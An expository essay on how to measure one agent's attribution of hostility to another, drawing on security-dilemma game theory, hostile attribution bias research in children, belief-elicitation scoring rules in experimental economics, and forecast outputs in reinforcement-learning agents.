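# Measuring attributed hostility in reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents

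## What it means for one agent to attribute hostility to another

Attributed hostility is the degree to which one agent believes that another wants to gain at its expense. An agent can expect an attack without attributing hostility, because an opponent may attack out of fear, by accident or from fixed habit. Political scientists have studied attributed hostility in governments, and psychologists have studied it in children. Such beliefs, or something that works like them, may also arise in software.

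A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to increase that reward. This does not require the agent to represent the other player, though a large network may come to do so. A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a network trained to predict text. The model receives a written description of the situation, and a surrounding program turns its written answer into a move. Such an agent can also write about its opponent. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which three commercial models played rival leaders over 21 games. Before each move, every model wrote an assessment of its opponent and a forecast of the opponent's next action.

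Without such a record, an observer can see only an agent's moves. These can look the same whether the agent attacks because it believes its counterpart is hostile, because attacking benefits it whatever the counterpart is like, or because it is programmed to attack in all circumstances.

### Two games and two strategies

Researchers most often study these questions in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher against either choice (5 rather than 3, 1 rather than 0), so in a single round a player that cares only about its score will defect whatever it believes about the other player, and an observer can't infer those beliefs from its move.

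Beliefs begin to matter when the same players meet repeatedly. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, while always-defect defects in every round. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player scores 30 against tit-for-tat and 9 against always-defect, while an always-defect player scores 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against always-defect. Choosing tit-for-tat over always-defect therefore loses one point if the opponent always defects and gains 16 if the opponent plays tit-for-tat. A player choosing between the two strategies should pick always-defect only when it is more than about 94 per cent sure that its opponent will play always-defect.

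Neither strategy contains a belief. Tit-for-tat defects after each defection by the other player and otherwise cooperates, but someone who saw only its choices could easily mistake it for a player whose suspicion rises and falls.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together or break away to chase a rabbit alone. Swapping the 5 and the 3 in the payoffs above produces a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 5 and a lone defector earns only 3. Jervis points out that players in the prisoner's dilemma have both offensive and defensive reasons to defect, since defection exploits a cooperator and protects against another defector. In the stag hunt, only the defensive reason remains. If *q* is the probability that the other player defects, cooperation earns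 5(1 − *q*) on average and defection earns 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, so cooperation is better when *q* is below two-thirds.

That threshold depends on the stakes. Jervis remarks that a hunter who will starve if he misses a meal is likely to defect even if he trusts his companions. If the lone cooperator's payoff is −10 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.15, and a player may defect even while believing that the other will very probably cooperate. Defection is therefore weak evidence of suspicion, even in the stag hunt, unless the observer knows what the player stood to lose.

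### Two opposite misreadings

Scholars of international relations have long studied the consequences of getting such beliefs wrong. Robert Jervis, in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, contrasted two accounts of how wars begin. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises them as opposite errors. In the spiral model, one state punishes another, expecting better behaviour. The other, frightened or angered, becomes more belligerent, and the first concludes that its punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, also expecting better behaviour, but the other infers weakness, demands more, and dismisses later warnings that are serious.

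Whether punishment or conciliation is the mistake depends largely on what the other state wants. If it is a security-seeker, which wants to keep what it has, attributed hostility is too high when it is punished as an aggressor, and the punishment starts the spiral. If it is an aggressor, which wants more than it has, conciliating it as a security-seeker invites the failure of deterrence, because attributed hostility is too low. A measure of attributed hostility therefore needs to detect too little suspicion as well as too much.

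Jervis's 1978 article explains how the excess can sustain itself. A government that knows its weapons are defensive may assume that everyone else knows it too. If another state objects to them, the government sees no innocent reason for the objection and takes it as proof of aggressive plans. Jervis illustrates this with a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. A frightened state seeking only security would also have objected, so the objection was weak evidence of aggressive plans. Jervis's example of the opposite error is British policy in the 1930s. The British were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started.

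*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) models the security dilemma with two types of player, "normal" and "bad". A normal player has stag-hunt preferences and would rather keep the peace with a peaceful opponent, while a bad player always attacks. The model measures mistrust as the prior probability that the opponent is bad. A normal player gets 1 from mutual peace, 0 from mutual attack, *g* (less than 1) from attacking a peaceful opponent, and −*l* from being attacked while peaceful. A normal player who expects normal opponents to stay peaceful will still attack if the probability of a bad opponent exceeds (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*). Above that threshold, two normal players attack each other, although both would have preferred peace and neither has reasoned incorrectly. The stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 corresponds to *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 0.25,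 which gives the same threshold of two-thirds as before.

### Hostile attribution bias

The idea that some individuals tend towards the hostile reading comes from developmental psychology. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes hostile attribution bias as the tendency to interpret social interactions as intentionally hostile. In an early and influential study, *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (1980), Kenneth Dodge worked with boys aged 7 to 12. Teachers and classmates had rated half of them as chronically aggressive.

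In one experiment described in *Children's Defensive Mindset* (2024), boys imagined that a peer had done something ambiguous, such as spilling milk on their lap. They explained why the peer had done it and said how they would respond. Boys who gave a hostile explanation said 60 per cent of the time that they would retaliate, compared with 26 per cent for boys who gave a benign one. Aggressive boys gave hostile explanations in 25 per cent of cases and the other boys in 17 per cent.

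The other experiment used a staged provocation. Each boy worked on a puzzle for a prize and then, during a break, heard a recording over an intercom that he took to be a rival entering his room. In the hostile version, the rival announced that he would wreck the puzzle; in the benign version, he tried to help and dropped it; in the ambiguous version, he remarked only that a lot of the puzzle was done, and a crash followed. The boy was then left alone with the rival's puzzle while a hidden camera filmed him. After the hostile version, 47 per cent of the aggressive boys and 40 per cent of the others retaliated. After the benign version, nobody did. After the ambiguous version, 20 per cent of the aggressive boys and 7 per cent of the others did.

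Only the milk-spilling study recorded an attributed motive. The puzzle experiment recorded only what the boys did, so the conclusion that the aggressive boys saw hostile intent in the ambiguous crash is an inference. It is reasonable, since the two groups behaved so similarly when the intent was clear, but boys who were simply readier to retaliate when in doubt would have produced the same result. The questionnaire that Lyu and colleagues studied presents fifteen short scenes, five intentional, five accidental and five ambiguous, and has separate questions about why the other person acted as they did and what the respondent would do about it.

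Later work has found the link between attribution and retaliation in many places. For *Hostile attributional bias and aggressive behavior in global context* (2015), Dodge, Malone and colleagues followed 1,299 children from twelve groups in nine countries. In every group, the same child was more likely to predict an aggressive response in situations where the child saw hostile intent than in those where the child saw benign intent. But in play groups that Dodge and a colleague filmed in the 1980s, a boy's tendency to see hostile intent correlated weakly with angry, reactive aggression (*r* = 0.20) and hardly at all with aggression in pursuit of some reward (*r* = 0.05). Hostile attribution can also occur without aggression. Depressed children made many hostile attributions, but they judged retaliation to be a bad response and tended to withdraw.

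The word "bias" is also a problem because it implies error, whereas these studies mostly compare children with one another. A child who sees more hostility than average may have met more of it. Dodge reports that aggressive children are better than most at detecting hostile intentions that are really there, and that many of them had experienced physical abuse, harsh parenting or chronic rejection by their peers. In his account of the international study, children in Zarqa, Jordan, made hostile attributions 54 per cent of the time and children in Jinan, China, 17 per cent. Those rates alone cannot establish which children were mistaken, because that depends on what a child with the same experience ought to have believed.

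### A probability and its benchmark

Game theory offers a way to state what an agent ought to believe. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy treat an opponent's type as a complete behaviour, in effect a program that takes the history of the game and returns a probability for each available action. An agent starts with prior probabilities over a set of types, compares what each type would have done with what the opponent did, and shifts its belief towards the types that predicted better. The approach goes back to John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s on games with private information.

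Attributed hostility can then be expressed as the probability that an agent assigns to its opponent being an aggressor. The Bayesian benchmark is the probability that correct updating would produce from a stated prior and the known behaviour of each type of opponent. The agent's error is the distance between the two probabilities.

Suppose that 30 per cent of opponents are aggressors, which attack with probability 0.8 in any round, and the rest are security-seekers, which attack with probability 0.2. Before play, the probability of an attack is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If the opponent attacks, the probability that it is an aggressor rises from 0.3 to (0.3 × 0.8)/0.38 = 0.63. The probability that it attacks again in the next round is then 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.58.

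| What the agent has observed | Probability of an aggressor | Forecast of an attack next round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| One attack | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| One attack, then a peaceful round | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Two attacks | 0.87 | 0.72 |

An agent that reports 0.85 after the first attack over-attributes hostility by 0.22. Its report is close to what a second attack would have justified. A peaceful second round should bring the belief back to 0.30, because in this example an attack favours the aggressor by four to one and a peaceful round favours the security-seeker by the same ratio. An agent that still reports 0.85 after the peaceful round over-attributes hostility by 0.55.

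Errors of this size can change which action is best for an agent. In the stag hunt described above, the agent in the example should cooperate, because the correct forecast of 0.58 is below the threshold of two-thirds. A belief of 0.85 implies a forecast of 0.71, which is above the threshold and makes defection the best response. Two security-seekers that both made this error could start a conflict even though, given their payoffs and the evidence, each should have cooperated.

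The same report of 0.85 can come from different errors. An agent that updates correctly will report 0.85 if it starts with a prior of 0.59 instead of 0.30. An agent with the right prior will report 0.85 if it treats an attack as about thirteen times as likely from an aggressor as from a non-aggressor, when the true ratio is four. Experimenters can distinguish these errors only if they also ask the agent for a probability before the first move.

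The benchmark also keeps us from mistaking a rational rise in suspicion for bias. Kydd, in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), analysed an arms race between states that may be greedy or security-seeking and found that a military build-up rationally increases the other side's fear, even without psychological bias. The rise from 0.30 to 0.63 is a small example of this. Restraint can likewise reduce fear, but only if a greedy state would lose something by imitating it. If greedy states kept the peace as often as security-seeking ones, a peaceful round would not change the observer's belief.

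The correct belief depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky allow for misperception, in which a player sees a peaceful act as an attack with some fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1 and the agent knows it, one apparent attack raises the probability of an aggressor only to 0.56, so the report of 0.85 is 0.29 too high. Similarly, in Payne's simulation, accidents occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the affected side knew that it had been an accident. Albrecht and colleagues also consider opponents whose type may change during play. If the type is redrawn at random each round, an attack in the first round gives no information about the opponent's type in the second, and the correct belief stays at 0.30.

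Unlike researchers who study children or governments, those who study software agents can program the opponents and set how often aggressors appear, which makes the benchmark exact. But the agent must also know how the opponents behave and how common aggressors are, or have had the chance to learn this. Otherwise its distance from the benchmark reflects ignorance of the rules as well as suspicion.

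### Why a forecast does not identify a motive

So far the example has had only two types of opponent, each with its own motive and attack rate, but real opponents can attack equally often for different reasons. Suppose the 30 per cent of frequent attackers are half greedy opponents, which attack for gain, and half frightened ones, which attack because they expect to be attacked. Both attack with probability 0.8. After one attack, the forecast of another is still 0.58, but the probability that the opponent is greedy is 0.32 rather than 0.63, and the probability that it is frightened is also 0.32. An agent can hold either set of beliefs about the opponent's motive and report the same forecast.

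Observing more rounds does not help an agent distinguish a greedy opponent from a frightened one when both types attack at the same rate. After a hundred rounds, the agent may be certain that its opponent attacks often but have no more reason than at the start to think the opponent is greedy rather than frightened. In the forecast phase of Payne's simulation, a model predicted its opponent's next action and gave its confidence, so this phase measured expected actions rather than attributed motives. The models' judgments of motive appeared in their written assessments. One model wrote that its opponent's mismatched signals meant either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and that it should assume deception. Both explanations would support a forecast of more surprises, but only the first implies that the opponent is deceitful.

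To separate greed from fear, one can ask an agent what the other would do if it were sure of not being attacked. A greedy opponent with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs would still attack, since it earns 5 from exploiting a cooperator and only 3 from mutual cooperation. A frightened opponent with stag-hunt payoffs would cooperate, since it earns 5 from mutual cooperation and only 3 from exploiting a cooperator. Suppose that, once assured of safety, the frightened type attacks only 20 per cent of the time while the greedy type still attacks 80 per cent of the time. An agent that puts all of its 0.63 on greed should answer 0.58 to the conditional question, the same as its ordinary forecast. An agent that divides the 0.63 equally between greed and fear should answer 0.39. The gap between the ordinary and conditional forecasts indicates the attributed fear.

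An always-defect program would also attack an opponent that posed no threat, even though it wants nothing, so the question does not distinguish a player that prefers attacking from one that simply always attacks. Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat the two as essentially equivalent, which is harmless in their model because they act alike. The difference matters for attributed hostility, and revealing it takes a further question, such as what the other would do if an attack brought it no gain. Where the experimenter has written the opponent, these questions can have known answers, because the experimenter can run the opponent's program under the stated condition and compare its behaviour with the agent's prediction.

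In a belief report rewarded for accuracy, an agent states a probability and receives a reward set by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which it earns the most on average by reporting the probability it actually believes. A stated judgment is a language model's answer to a question about another agent's intent, given as a rating, a probability or free text. An internal reading is the output of a probe, a simple predictor that researchers train to recover information about the opponent from the activity inside an agent's network.

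## How economists pay people to report their beliefs

People who earn nothing for an accurate report have no financial reason to think hard about the question or to answer it honestly. Economists therefore often pay for reported beliefs, and they try to design the payment so that an honest report earns the most on average. Simply paying a player the probability it gave to whatever then happens does not achieve this. Suppose the player believes that its opponent will attack with probability 0.6. An honest report of 0.6 earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.60, so the player does best by claiming to be certain.

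### The quadratic scoring rule

The quadratic scoring rule removes the reward for exaggeration by squaring the error. Let *x* be 1 if the attack happens and 0 if it does not, and let *q* be the reported probability. The score is 1 − (*x* − *q*)². A player whose true belief is *p* expects a score of

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. An honest report therefore has the highest expected score, and a misreport lowers that score by the square of its distance from the belief.

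| Report | Score if attacked | Score if not attacked | Average score at a belief of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Small misreports cost very little. If a full score is worth $8, a player whose belief is 0.6 loses 8 cents on average by reporting 0.5 and 72 cents by reporting 0.9. Even a weak motive to misreport slightly can outweigh a penalty of a few cents.

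Risk aversion is one such motive. In the table, an honest report of 0.6 earns either 0.84 or 0.64, while a report of 0.5 earns 0.75 whatever happens. A player who dislikes uncertainty may give up 0.01 on average to get the same payment either way. The pull toward 0.5 grows as beliefs move away from it. If a player's satisfaction rises with the square root of the money, a player whose true belief is 0.8 reports about 0.74.

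### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed a payment that in theory removes this pull. The player wins a fixed prize if its squared error is smaller than a random number. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a player with a squared error of 0.16 wins with probability 0.84. The chance of winning therefore equals the quadratic score, so the scores in the table become probabilities of winning the prize. Because the only outcomes are the prize or nothing, anyone who wants the prize should maximise their overall chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk.

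The argument still assumes that the player combines two kinds of uncertainty. A player with a belief of 0.6 has to recognise that a 60 per cent chance of facing one lottery and a 40 per cent chance of facing another together give a 76 per cent chance of the prize. Someone who considers the two lotteries separately may choose differently.

The binarized rule had become the preferred method in experimental economics by the time Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested it in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. The rule is difficult to test because researchers usually do not know what a person really believes, so Danz and colleagues told participants the correct probability. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen and learned that the computer would select the red one with a chance of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in ten. They then reported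 how likely it was that the computer had selected red. Each student did this in ten periods, with a prize of $8.

The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The groups, each with about 60 students, differed in what else they learned about the payment. The table gives the percentage of reports that differed from the stated probability.

| Information about the payment | All probabilities | Probability of 0.5 | Other probabilities |
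|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 |
| A verbal description of the procedure | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 |
| No details | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 |

Students who could see the chances of winning misreported about twice as often as students who saw no details. Their errors were large, averaging 0.17, and tended towards 0.5. When the true probability was not 0.5, 54 per cent of their false reports lay between it and 0.5, and 33 per cent lay between it and the nearer extreme. Students who saw no details did not show this tendency. A fifth group started without details but, after each period, saw the chances of winning that resulted from its reports. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two periods to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

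People may misreport because of the winning chances they see on the screen. With a true probability of 0.8, an honest report gives a 96 per cent chance of winning if the urn is red and 36 per cent if it is blue. A report of 0.7 gives 91 and 51 per cent. The lower report reduces the overall chance of winning from 84 to 83 per cent, because red is four times as likely as blue, but it looks like giving up 5 percentage points to gain 15. One student wrote that sticking to 50–50 secured a 75 per cent chance whichever urn came up. Danz and colleagues measured risk aversion separately and found that it did not predict who misreported. When they offered another 162 people the same pairs of winning chances without mentioning beliefs, most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance.

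A pull towards 0.5 in reported beliefs would make errors in attributed hostility look smaller than they are. Danz and colleagues modelled each report as a weighted average of the true belief and 0.5, and estimated a weight of 0.29 on 0.5 for probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. In the previous section's example, the player's belief of 0.85 was 0.22 above the Bayesian benchmark. With the same weight, the player would report 0.75 and appear to over-attribute hostility by only 0.12.

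Giving participants payment details can also hide differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on competition in which men had been more confident than women who performed equally well. Without payment details, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher. With the details, the gap was 4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A study comparing suspicious and trusting players could miss a real difference in the same way.

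### Replies to the test

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. Their reanalysis makes a statistical mistake less likely, but it does not show whether other people using a different screen would behave the same way.

Healy and Kagel's undated seminar slides, *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, report much more honest behaviour. Participants at Ohio State University answered questions alone and in teams of two, and the researchers read the teams' typed conversations for signs of what members really believed. On an easy question whose correct answer was 60 per cent, 96.6 per cent of individuals who could see the binarized rule's incentives answered correctly, compared with 92.1 per cent of those who saw no details. On a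 question about a coin flip, 84.8 per cent were correct when they could see the incentives and 93.7 per cent when they saw no details. Only 8 of the 61 teams using the binarized rule ever reported something other than a belief they had stated in the chat. Healy and Kagel also tested the flawed payment from the start of this section, under which someone with a belief of 0.6 should report 1. About 90 per cent of individuals still reported 0.6, so many people apparently report honestly whether or not the incentives reward it.

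Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen caused much of the misreporting. Its clickable slider could make exact answers awkward to enter, and the chances of winning shown on the screen changed as the slider moved. Students who saw no details also used the slider but made far fewer errors, so the changing numbers are a more likely explanation than the slider alone. Danz and colleagues concluded something similar. The easy questions at Ohio State also had answers of 50 and 60 per cent, so a pull towards the middle could have changed people's reports only slightly. In both sets of experiments, people reported well when they knew that honesty maximised their chance of winning and did not see the numbers as they decided.

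Healy and Kagel recommend paying players with a multiple price list instead. The player sees a hundred rows, each with a choice between winning $8 if the event happens and winning $8 with a stated probability, which rises from 1 to 100 per cent. The player's report is the probability at which it switches from the event to the lottery. The computer then picks one row at random and pays according to the player's choice in that row. A player that switches too early or too late has chosen the option it likes less in some rows. The player never has to combine two lotteries, so it reports honestly as long as it chooses the option it prefers in each row. The drawback is that misreporting costs the player half as much as under the binarized rule.

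Simpler methods may sometimes do as well. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a post on a research blog, reports that paid methods did not always produce better data than plain unpaid questions in an online experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon. The paid methods were the binarized rule and a relative of the price list. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. If theory predicts that behaviour changes at a certain probability, the experimenter can ask only whether the belief is above or below it. In the stag hunt from the previous section, that probability is two-thirds. A single choice between $8 if the opponent attacks and $8 with probability two-thirds would show whether the player's belief is above or below that threshold, but not how far it is from the Bayesian benchmark.

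### When paying for a forecast changes the game

So far the forecast has been the only source of income. A player that also earns money from its moves in a game can use one source to insure against a low payoff from the other. Suppose a player cooperates in the stag hunt, which earns it 5 points if the other player cooperates and 0 if the other defects. It thinks the other will defect with probability 0.3, and its forecast earns up to 5 more points under the quadratic rule. If it honestly forecasts 0.3, its total is 2.55 points if the other defects and 9.55 if the other cooperates. If it forecasts 0.5, the totals are 3.75 and 8.75. The false forecast lowers its average total by 0.2 but raises its worst outcome by 1.2, so a cautious player may well choose it.

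This kind of hedging raises the reported probability of an attack, because in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma a player is worse off when the other defects, whatever it does itself. An experimenter could therefore mistake caution about money for suspicion of the opponent. According to *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026), Blanco, Engelmann, Koch and Normann (2010) found that people who earned money from both a game and a reported belief exploited opportunities to hedge in some problems, distorting their moves, their reports or both. A common remedy is to pay for either the game or the forecast, chosen at random, so that one payment can never make up for a loss on the other.

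Random payment does not remove another distortion, which is that people can gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer and predicting that it is wrong. Suppose a quiz pays $1 for a right answer and then up to $3, under the quadratic rule, for the student's reported probability of having been right. A student who thinks answers A and B are equally likely, and knows that C is wrong, expects $0.50 + $2.25 = $2.75 from choosing A and reporting 0.5. Choosing C and reporting 0 earns a certain $3. Paying for only one of the two parts, chosen at random, halves both expected amounts, so choosing C still pays more on average.

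Pęski and Stewart work out which questions an experimenter can reward without creating such temptations. The payment must make the honest report uniquely best and leave the best action in the original problem unchanged, whatever the person believes. Such a payment always exists if the question asks about the payoff that the person expects from the chosen action, or about that payoff plus an amount that the action can't affect. An example of the second kind is the difference between the payoff and the best one possible in hindsight. In the quiz, a price list would work. If *p* is the student's probability of being right, the average chance of winning the prize under the list is (1 + *p*²)/2. This rises with *p*, so a deliberate wrong answer lowers the chance of winning. No suitable payment exists for some other questions, such as how likely the person is to score above a fixed cutoff on a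 test with several questions.

Paying a player to forecast its opponent's move in a single simultaneous round causes no difficulty, because the player's own move cannot affect the opponent's. But Pęski and Stewart point out that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the opponent's action depends on the history of play, which includes the forecaster's own moves. If an opponent is unpredictable after a peaceful round but always retaliates after an attack, a player paid enough for accurate forecasts could gain by attacking to make the opponent's next move predictable. Keeping the forecast payment small compared with the payoffs of the game reduces this incentive.

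Asking people for their beliefs may also change how they play, by making them think about their opponent when they otherwise wouldn't. The evidence is mixed. In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2022) cite Croson (2000), who found that asking changed behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and work by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker that found mostly insignificant effects. Pęski and Stewart report that Rutström and Wilcox (2009) found that paying for beliefs affected play in a repeated game, perhaps because it changed how people thought about the game. Experimenters therefore need a comparison group that is never asked to state beliefs.

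### Forecasts in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024) makes such a comparison in a large study. The details here come from the working paper, first circulated in 2021 and revised in 2022. About 300 people played a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 51 units for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22. Half of the 16 sessions used matches of exactly eight rounds. In the other half, each round had a seven-in-eight chance of leading to another, so matches lasted eight rounds on average, but nobody knew which round would be the last. Players got new partners after each match.

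The experimenters did not mention beliefs until after the first four matches, when they paused the session and explained the forecasting task. In every later round, each player chose an action and then, before seeing what the other had done, stated the probability from 0 to 100 that the other had cooperated. One forecast was drawn at random from the whole session, and the binarized rule used it to set the player's chance of winning 50 units. This prize was about what one round of mutual cooperation paid, so players had little reason to change their play to suit their forecasts. Aoyagi and colleagues found no sign that the questions changed behaviour. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between matches with and without forecasts, and in the eight-round game cooperation rates matched those of an earlier experiment with the same payoffs and no belief questions.

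The average forecast differed from the actual rate of cooperation by less than one percentage point in the eight-round game and by about two points in the first eight rounds of the open-ended game. Players who cooperated in the first round but whose partner defected lowered their forecasts by more than 40 points on average. After seven rounds of unbroken cooperation, players in the eight-round game put the chance of cooperation in the eighth round below 60 per cent, while players in the open-ended game put it above 95 per cent. The history was the same in both games and gave players no new reason to think worse of their partner. Those in the eight-round game evidently expected more defection because there were no later rounds in which their partner could benefit from having cooperated.

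Individual forecasts were less reliable than the averages. Aoyagi and colleagues divided probabilities into three equal ranges and checked whether a player's forecast fell in the same range as the actual rate of cooperation. In the first round of the open-ended game, 67 per cent of forecasts did, but in the second round this fell to 29 per cent among players who had cooperated and whose partner had defected. A measure of attributed hostility would be most useful after an unprovoked defection like this, but such defections are rare, so players have few chances to learn what usually follows.

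The largest average error came in the first round of the open-ended game, where forecasts in the later matches were 11 points too pessimistic. The gap was 5.8 points in the second round and had almost vanished by the third. The first-round error persisted as players gained experience because cooperation rose over the session and forecasts rose without catching up. In 58 per cent of cases, a player's first-round forecast differed by more than 20 points from the rate of cooperation that player had met, so players were not simply reporting what they had seen.

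The binarized rule may account for part of this pessimism. More than 80 per cent of players cooperated in the first round, so people who expected this but reported probabilities closer to 50 per cent would have looked too pessimistic. But first-round cooperation was similarly high in the eight-round game, where forecasts missed by only about four points, and a general tendency to report closer to 50 per cent would have produced similar gaps in both games. Players also gave forecasts above 95 per cent after long cooperation, so they were willing to report extreme probabilities. Some of the pessimism was probably real, though it concerned whether others would cooperate rather than their motives.

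### From forecasts to beliefs about strategies

A series of forecasts can reveal more than a single one, because strategies that begin alike may respond differently to what happens later. Aoyagi and colleagues explain their method with a player who thinks only three strategies are possible. One always defects, one always cooperates, and the third, "grim", cooperates until either side defects and then defects for ever.

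Before the first round, the player reports a 0.6 probability that the opponent will cooperate. Only always-defect starts by defecting, so the player must assign it 0.4 and the other two strategies a combined 0.6. The player then defects while the opponent cooperates. The opponent's cooperation rules out always-defect, and the player's defection separates the other two strategies, because grim will now defect and always-cooperate will not. For the second round, the player reports a 0.1 probability of cooperation, so the player must now assign 0.1 to always-cooperate and 0.9 to grim. Multiplying these by the original 0.6 gives initial beliefs of 0.06 for always-cooperate and 0.54 for grim.

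In the second forecast in this example, the player gives a 90 per cent chance of defection because it believes its opponent is cooperative but about to punish the player's own defection. Read alone, the forecast might suggest extreme suspicion.

With real data, Aoyagi and colleagues considered ten strategies and allowed for errors in how opponents carried them out and in how players reported their forecasts. They first grouped players by the strategy that best fitted their moves. For each group, they then found the beliefs about opponents' strategies that made the group's forecasts most likely, assuming players updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

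The most useful comparison is between the players who always defected in each game, who made up 10 per cent of players in the open-ended game and 12 per cent in the eight-round game. In the open-ended game, their estimated belief was that every opponent would always defect, although only about 9 per cent of the population did so. In the eight-round game, they put a weight of only 0.07 on always-defect. They put the largest weight, 0.75, on a strategy that cooperates until the seventh round unless provoked, though the data could not separate it from some similar strategies. Players with the same record of moves therefore held almost opposite beliefs, expecting defection in the open-ended game and a good deal of cooperation in the eight-round game.

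These estimates come from small groups, and the weight of 1.00 on always-defect has a standard error of 0.24. Aoyagi and colleagues also found that players tended to overestimate how many others shared their own strategy. The defectors in the open-ended game may have assumed that others were like them, without inferring anything from their opponents' actions.

The assumption that players update their beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule, is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to measure bias. Suppose a player starts with an accurate view of how common defectors are but reads too much into a single defection. The method cannot represent this overreaction, so it can fit the player's pessimistic later forecasts only by changing the estimated initial belief or adding reporting error. Researchers can detect overreaction by comparing the raw forecasts, rather than the recovered beliefs, with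 a Bayesian benchmark.

Gill and Rosokha avoided this step by asking about strategies directly. In each of 25 matches of an open-ended prisoner's dilemma, their 394 participants chose one of ten listed strategies, which a computer then played for them. In the first and last matches, after choosing, they also estimated how other people's choices were distributed over the ten strategies, and the quadratic rule set their payment for these estimates. Average beliefs matched the actual distribution quite well even before participants had any experience. People who scored high on a survey measure of trust later responded more strongly to cooperation, and those who scored low responded more strongly to its absence. This is direct evidence that people draw different lessons from experience, although a list of strategies may lead players to consider possibilities they would not have thought of themselves.

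Beliefs about an opponent's strategy are the closest laboratory counterpart to beliefs about the opponent's type. Unlike a forecast of actions, they distinguish an opponent who defects first from one who defects only in reply. But "type" in these studies means a plan of action, and the belief that an opponent always defects does not specify a motive, such as greed or fear. Aoyagi and colleagues deliberately kept their question simple and did not ask the conditional questions that could distinguish these motives.

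A scoring rule also needs an outcome that the experimenter can check. The computer records whether an opponent cooperated, and in Gill and Rosokha's experiment it also records which strategy the opponent chose. But there is no record of why a human opponent chose it, so the experimenter cannot score a report about motive.

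## Applying belief payments to learning agents and language models

Paying for accurate forecasts works on people because they want money. Money does not motivate a reinforcement-learning agent, so the incentive has to come from training, which adjusts the network weights that determine the agent's outputs. The experimenter can add the forecast score to the reward the agent earns for its actions, or use it to form a separate loss, a measure of error that training reduces directly. A score calculated only after training can measure the forecasts' accuracy but cannot have influenced them.

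### Adding a belief output

Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict another player's moves while learning to play. They started from a standard network that outputs a probability for each action the agent could take and an estimate of future reward. Both outputs depend on the same earlier layers, which turn an image of the game into features.

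The researchers added a third output, which gives a probability for each action the other player could take. The loss for this forecast is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the other player actually took. If the other player attacks, a forecast of 0.8 for an attack produces a loss of 0.22, and a forecast of 0.2 produces a loss of 1.61. This loss is a proper scoring rule with the sign reversed. Training multiplies it by a chosen weight, adds it to the agent's other losses and adjusts the whole network to reduce the total.

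Hernandez-Leal and colleagues added the extra output to make agents play better. Agents with it earned more reward than agents without it, both in a task where two players carry an object together and in a small version of the bombing game Pommerman. The other players followed fixed rules and did not learn. The output contained only forecasts of actions, with no information about type or motive.

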